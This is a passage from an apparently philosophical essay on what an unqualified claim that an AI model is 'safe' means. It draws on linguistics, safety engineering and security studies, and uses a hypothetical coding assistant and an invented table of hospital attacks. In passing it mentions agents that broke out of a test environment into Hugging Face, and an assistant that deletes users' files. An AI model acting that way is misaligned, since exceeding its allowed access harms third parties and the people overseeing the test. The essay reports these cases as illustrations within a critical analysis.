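The first premise is easy to support. The coding assistant stayed within the limit on extra intrusions when measured against one baseline and exceeded it when measured against another, though the assistant itself had not changed.

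The meaning of "safe" depends on the threat outside AI too. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that anyone who calls a design safe should answer the question "safe against what?" People hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses, but traditionally not for most of the harm caused when people dive from it, throw things at the boats underneath or commit crimes in its dark corners. Suppose a bridge could carry twice its heaviest load, but two people a year died after diving from it. A structural engineer could truthfully call it safe while a lifeguard truthfully called it unsafe.

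Confidence in the risk estimate belongs on the list as well. Two rope bridges might each have an estimated one in 10,000 chance of collapsing this year, but one estimate is based on a decade of testing by engineers and the other is a guess about an unmarked rope. Many people would call only the first bridge safe. Möller's thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006) argues that safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk, because common engineering principles make little sense otherwise.

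The other two premises are weaker.

### Context can supply the missing values

Plenty of ordinary adjectives depend on context and still have a meaning. The linguists Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, discuss the sentence "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive." In a conversation about space missions it is false, because Pathfinder was cheap for NASA. In a conversation about things called "Pathfinder", which might include compasses and mountain bikes, it is true. Roughly, "*x* is expensive" is true when

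cost of *x* > standard for comparison class *C*,

and the conversation determines *C*. The word contributes the same rule each time.

"Safe" could work in a similar way, with the rule

risk from *x* under threat model *T* ≤ limit *L*,

where the conversation determines *T*, *L* and, for a comparative claim, the baseline. If so, the critic has confused a sentence with a particular use of it. The sentence "it is safe" has gaps, but someone who says it on a given occasion may leave none.

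"Safe" depends more on context than "expensive" does. Fauconnier and Turner (2002), in *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, compare "The child is safe", "The beach is safe" and "The shovel is safe". In their view, "safe" in these sentences prompts the listener to imagine dangers that suit the noun and the situation, rather than assigning a property. A father watching his daughter dig would take the first to mean that nothing will hurt her, and the third to mean that she won't cut herself on the shovel. If the tide had just come in over their things, he would take the third to mean that the shovel hadn't floated away. The context has to settle who or what might be harmed, as well as how likely the harm may be.

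*Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2003) gives the example of "dolphin-safe". On a tin of tuna, it means somebody took measures to avoid harming dolphins. Applied to divers who search for mines under the protection of dolphins, it would mean the dolphins keep the divers safe. Shoppers can't work out the meaning on the tin from the two words alone. They also have to know that fishing can harm dolphins and that people worry about it.

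Colleagues often know from shared context which threat a safety claim covers. If three engineers have spent the morning on a bug that deletes files, and one asks whether the new version is safe, the others will understand "yes" as a claim about deleted files, not about biological weapons. In this case, an unqualified "it is safe" does specify at least one of the parameters, the threat model.

Readers of a public announcement don't have the shared context of people who have been talking together. Fauconnier and Turner write that people who have to judge an expression out of context construct a minimal context for it, typically from the strongest defaults. Most buyers of tuna probably share a default. Readers of "this model is safe" may not, since a parent may think of a chatbot's advice to a depressed teenager, a banker may think of leaked account details, and a biologist may think of weapons.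 Each of them ends up with a fairly definite claim. They may not notice that their claims differ, and the company may have evidence for only one of the three.

Context is even less help in setting the limit on acceptable risk. People can agree that someone is tall without agreeing on a height in centimetres, and the exact height rarely matters. It matters much more whether a customer's chance of losing her files is one in a thousand or one in a million, and the context of a conversation would rarely show which of these counts as safe.

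Treating "safe" too much like "expensive" is also risky. For adjectives like "expensive", Kennedy and McNally take the standard to be a norm or average for the comparison class. If "safe" worked the same way, an AI system would be safe whenever it was less dangerous than the typical AI system, and a run of dangerous releases would lower the standard for the next one.

### "Safe" as the absence of all danger

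Somebody could reply instead that "safe" needs no threshold from the context because it already has one, zero risk. Möller (2012), in *The Concepts of Risk and Safety*, distinguishes this absolute sense from a relative one. A car is unsafe in the absolute sense because any trip could end in an accident, but it can be safe in the relative sense if an accident is unlikely and the car's safety features would limit the injuries. One writer on aviation uses the absolute sense when he says that "safety means no harm". The US Supreme Court used the relative sense when it held that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk free".

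Linguists have some evidence for the absolute sense. Kennedy and McNally observe that people can say a treatment is "completely safe" but hardly that it is "completely dangerous". They infer that the scale for "safe" has a top, where no danger remains, but no bottom, because a dangerous treatment could always be more dangerous. Frazier, Clifton and Stolterfoht write in *Scale structure* that Rotstein and Winter go further and hold that the standard for "safe" is the lack of danger, just as the standard for "clean" is the lack of dirt.

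On this reading, an unqualified "it is safe" has fairly definite content. A company that says this is claiming that its assistant cannot harm anyone, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. The claim needs no baseline or threat model, because it covers all of them. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Möller points out that drawing a blank ticket in a lottery is an unwanted event but not a matter of safety, so the damage has to reach some minimum level.

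If "safe" means free of all risk, a claim that something is safe is almost always false. Even staying at home carries some risk, as Möller notes. Such a claim can be true if the speaker names the harm. For example, a model that can only respond to an X-ray with "refer" or "do not refer" has no risk of giving anyone a recipe for nerve gas. But if every general claim of safety were false, a customer would learn nothing from hearing one, and it would be hard to explain why people keep making them.

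One explanation is that "safe" means zero danger, but people use it loosely to mean very little danger. Similarly, a theatre manager may say "the theatre is empty tonight" when four people have turned up. Kennedy and McNally suggest that such a statement can be strictly false but close enough to the truth to be acceptable and informative, with the context determining how close is enough. This explanation still needs a threshold for how little danger counts as nearly none. Listeners can roughly estimate how many people count as nearly none from the theatre's size and usual attendance, but customers have nothing comparable for judging how many deleted files do.

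It is also doubtful that the absolute sense is the ordinary one. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) studied everyday uses of the words and found that people often use "safe" in the comparative form, which they take as evidence against treating it as an all-or-nothing concept. This evidence is weak by itself, because all-or-nothing words can have comparatives too. "Straight" usually requires an object to be completely straight, according to Kennedy and McNally, yet one rod can be straighter than another because it is nearer to being completely straight.

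A better test uses an adjective and its comparative in one sentence. Siu, in *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, discusses "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner than the blue one." The sentence doesn't sound contradictory, as it would if "clean" meant free of all dirt. Siu challenges the defence that "clean" is absolute and its first use here is loose. "Both cars are safe, but this one is safer" sounds just as natural, but it sounds wrong if "safe" is changed to "completely safe". That pattern would make sense if "completely safe" were absolute and plain "safe" usually relative.

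These tests may give different answers for different uses of a word. In *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, Sassoon warns researchers who apply the tests to pay attention to which interpretation of an adjective they are testing. "Safe" seems to have several dimensions, since a car can protect its passengers well but be easy to steal.

Möller considers both senses legitimate and asks only that people keep them apart, but a speaker has an incentive to blur them. The company can let customers understand "safe" in the absolute sense when it sells them the assistant, then explain that nothing is free of risk after the first customer loses a hard disk.

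### Verdicts that hold on every reasonable choice

Unspecified parameters may not affect whether a system counts as safe. The critic's first premise, that the verdict can change with them, is true of some systems and false of others. An ordinary supermarket mushroom is safe to eat on any reasonable choice of eater, harm and limit, and a death cap is unsafe on all of them. For a mushroom that is poisonous raw but edible after boiling, the verdict depends on whether the threat model includes people who don't read the label.

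Philosophers who study vagueness have a rule for this. Let *K* be the set of reasonable choices. Then "it is safe" is

- true if the system passes on every choice in *K*,
- false if it fails on every choice in *K*,
- and neither if it passes on some and fails on others.

A safety claim can have a definite meaning without a stated threat model, comparison class or threshold if it is true on every reasonable choice of them, or false on every one. A spelling checker with no network access is safe on any reasonable choice, and a coding assistant that wipes the user's disk in one session out of ten is not. The environment from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test also seems unsafe on any reasonable choice for a test of hacking ability.

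If a developer uses "safe" to mean safe under every reasonable choice of threat model, comparison class and threshold, leaving out these parameters makes the claim stronger. A system that a criminal group could use to close a hospital can still be "safe against novices", but it can't be safe in this broader sense, because it is hard to see how a reasonable person could leave criminals out of the threat model altogether.

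The wider *K* is, the fewer cases the rule decides, and for limits on risk *K* can be very wide. For example, under both the British and the Swiss limits on accidents with 1,000 deaths, a yearly probability above one in ten thousand is unacceptable and one below one in 100 billion is acceptable, but there is no common verdict on anything in between. The two sets of limits cover different activities, which may justify part of the gap. But someone who knew only that such a risk lay between those figures could not use the rule to call it safe or unsafe.

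The word "reasonable" is also open to dispute. A company could defend almost any safety claim by calling unwelcome choices of threat model, comparison class or threshold unreasonable, and critics could defeat almost any claim by counting far-fetched choices as reasonable. This hardly matters for systems that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. The leading general-purpose models are neither, since their developers judge them too dangerous to release without safeguards but acceptable with them.

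### What the audience would take it to mean

The values of these parameters might come from the audience rather than the speaker. If a shop sells a toy as "safe", parents will reasonably assume that a toddler can chew it. If a child then chokes on it, the shopkeeper can't reply that he meant safe for adults. On this view, an unqualified claim means what its intended audience would reasonably take it to mean.

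This gives the coding assistant's announcement a minimum meaning. A customer would take "safe to release" to cover at least ordinary use by people like her, and to rule out any risk great enough that she wouldn't have bought the product had she known of it. If the assistant wiped files in one session out of twenty, the announcement would be false, even though the company never mentioned files or a failure rate.

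The evidence on what audiences take "safe" to mean is mixed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering*, people often use "safety" in everyday language to mean absolute safety, the certainty that no accident will happen, while engineers can achieve only relative safety. ISO and IEC advise against the word because the public misreads it as protection from every hazard. But the comparatives that Boholm and colleagues found suggest that people also think of safety in degrees. Boholm and colleagues also report that the risk terms rarely have numerical meanings in everyday language, so an audience is unlikely to take "safe" to include a limit of one in a thousand.

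Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, complains that safety is often defined only indirectly, through the processes and classifications that matter in practical safety engineering. An expert used to such definitions could take "it is safe" to mean that the system has passed the required checks, while a customer takes it to mean that the system won't hurt her.

An audience's understanding can make the meaning of "safe" partly definite even when these parameters aren't stated. When Anthropic's representative told British MPs that the company thought its deployed models were safe and had mitigations in place, an MP could reasonably infer that it didn't expect the models to do serious harm to her constituents. The mention of mitigations should have made it clear that "safe" didn't mean free of all danger, because a system with no dangers wouldn't need them. But one listener could reasonably have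 taken the claim to cover attacks by foreign states, while another could reasonably have taken it to cover only use by ordinary customers.

It also settles only what was claimed, not whether the claim is true. The assistant could still delete customers' files even if every customer felt safe with it.

### The same question about "security"

Scholars of international relations had a similar argument about "national security". Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that when such formulas become popular, they may not mean the same thing to different people. He thought that the term, used "without specifications", causes more confusion than political advice or scholarship can tolerate, but that it was an exaggeration to call it nothing but a source of confusion. The political scientist David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, corrects the many later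 readers who thought Wolfers had dismissed the concept as meaningless.

Baldwin develops those specifications and separates the concept of security from two questions that people argue about under its name: which values, of which people, deserve protection, and how serious the threats to those values are. Someone who wants "environmental security" and someone who wants more tanks may share a concept of security and disagree about both questions. The same could be true of two people who dispute whether an AI model is safe because one is thinking of discrimination and the other of biological weapons. To settle their dispute, they need to say which harm they mean, but they don't need a new definition of "safe".

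Some scholars call security "essentially contested", meaning that it is so laden with values that no argument or evidence could establish one correct use. In the strongest version of this view, there are no grounds for preferring any conception of security to another. Baldwin doubts that the label fits. An essentially contested concept has to express an appraisal, as "champion" does in sport, and people have to disagree about the concept itself rather than about policies that suit their interests. "Safe" probably meets the first condition, since calling a product safe is usually praise, but it is less clear that it meets the second. Most of the disagreements over AI models in 2026 were about which harms to consider, what to compare with and how much risk to allow, all of which people can debate with evidence and reasons.

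Buzan, another security scholar, suggested that policy-makers find the ambiguity of "national security" useful. Baldwin notes that governments have used the concept to justify suspending civil liberties and making war. A company that calls its model safe benefits in the same way, though less, because each reader can assume the claim covers the danger she worries about most.

Wolfers' conclusion fits "safe" better than the critic's. The word has a meaning, and an unqualified claim that a system is safe often has a definite core, which would be false if the system were dangerous enough. That core may be enough for a spelling checker, or among colleagues who know what they are discussing. But it leaves open most of the questions that a regulator, a hospital or a careful customer would want to ask about a general-purpose model that millions of strangers will use.

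### A true claim that is no use

Specifying all of these parameters doesn't guarantee a useful claim. The Titanic had sixteen compartments, and Hansson writes that four of them could fill with water without danger. The claim "this ship will stay afloat with any four compartments flooded" specified a system, a threat and a limit, and it may well have been true. People concluded from it that the ship was unsinkable, and it sailed with lifeboats for only about half of those on board. *Absolute Safety* (In Compliance Magazine) puts the chance of sinking under the designers' conditions at zero, but those conditions did not include the iceberg.

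The same article discusses the hotel walkway that collapsed in Kansas City. The original design was weak but would probably have held. It was also difficult or impossible to assemble, so builders put up a modified version, which collapsed. A claim about the original design's strength could have been correct but useless to the guests, because the walkway was not built to that design.

Hansson adds a case in which the safety claim is broad. A shipbuilder designs a ship with an extremely low calculated probability of sinking, and an economist calculates that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still include them because the calculations may be wrong. So even a precise claim about the hull that covers every danger anyone has thought of doesn't settle whether the ship should have lifeboats.

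Suppose the company with the coding assistant replaces its one-word announcement with this: "Over the next year, novices with ordinary accounts will carry out no more successful attacks on hospitals with our assistant available than they would with last year's models alone." The company gives its evidence and a confidence level, and the claim is true. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Successful attacks on hospitals per year | Without AI | With last year's models | With the new assistant as well |
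|---|---|---|---|
| By novices | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| By criminal groups | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 13 |

The claim compares the two 4s in the first row. Hospitals face 13 attacks a year, 10 more than they would without AI, and the claim covers none of the increase. The word "novices" excludes the 6 attacks that criminal groups add with the new assistant, and the comparison with "last year's models" excludes the 4 that earlier models had already added.

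You can test whether a claim is useful by asking whether anyone would act differently if it were false. The head of security at a hospital has to decide whether to pay for backups that an intruder can't reach. If novices carried out 6 attacks with the new assistant instead of 4, the total would be 15 instead of 13, and she would probably buy the backups in either case, so the claim doesn't answer her question well. It is more useful to the company's own staff, who need to know whether last year's filters against novices are still good enough.

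It could also mislead her if somebody shortened it. A headline writer with room for six words would write something like "New AI assistant safe, company says", which would leave out all the conditions that made the original true.

The choice of parameters can also hide a value judgment. The company treats the 4 earlier attacks as normal by using last year's models as the baseline, and the patients of those hospitals might disagree. It leaves the victims of organised crime out of the count by choosing novices. There may be good reasons for both choices, but a reader is more likely to notice a value judgment in the word "safe", which raises the question "safe enough for whom?", than in the definition of a comparison group.

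A numerical safety threshold can also depend on an unstated moral judgment. A limit on expected deaths treats a small chance of a huge accident as equal to a larger chance of a small one if the expected deaths are the same. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, objects that there can be moral reasons to consider one of them worse. A company that promised "at most one expected death" would be taking a side in that dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

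A definition of safety can even include the benefits of the activity. Möller cites the US Department of Defense, which defined safety as protecting people and equipment "consistent with mission requirements". Under that definition, an aircraft that killed one pilot in fifty could count as safe if the mission was important enough. Möller thinks the department was describing acceptable risk, and that a risk can be acceptable even if the activity isn't safe. A soldier who heard that the aircraft was "acceptably risky, given the mission" would at least know to ask about the mission.

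The parameters should come from the decision somebody has to make, rather than from the tests the company happens to have run. For the hospital, that means considering all attackers and the total number of attacks. The company could keep its sentence about novices and add another: "We expect criminal groups to carry out six more attacks a year with our assistant than without it." The head of security needs this second sentence, though it would be harder for the company to publish.
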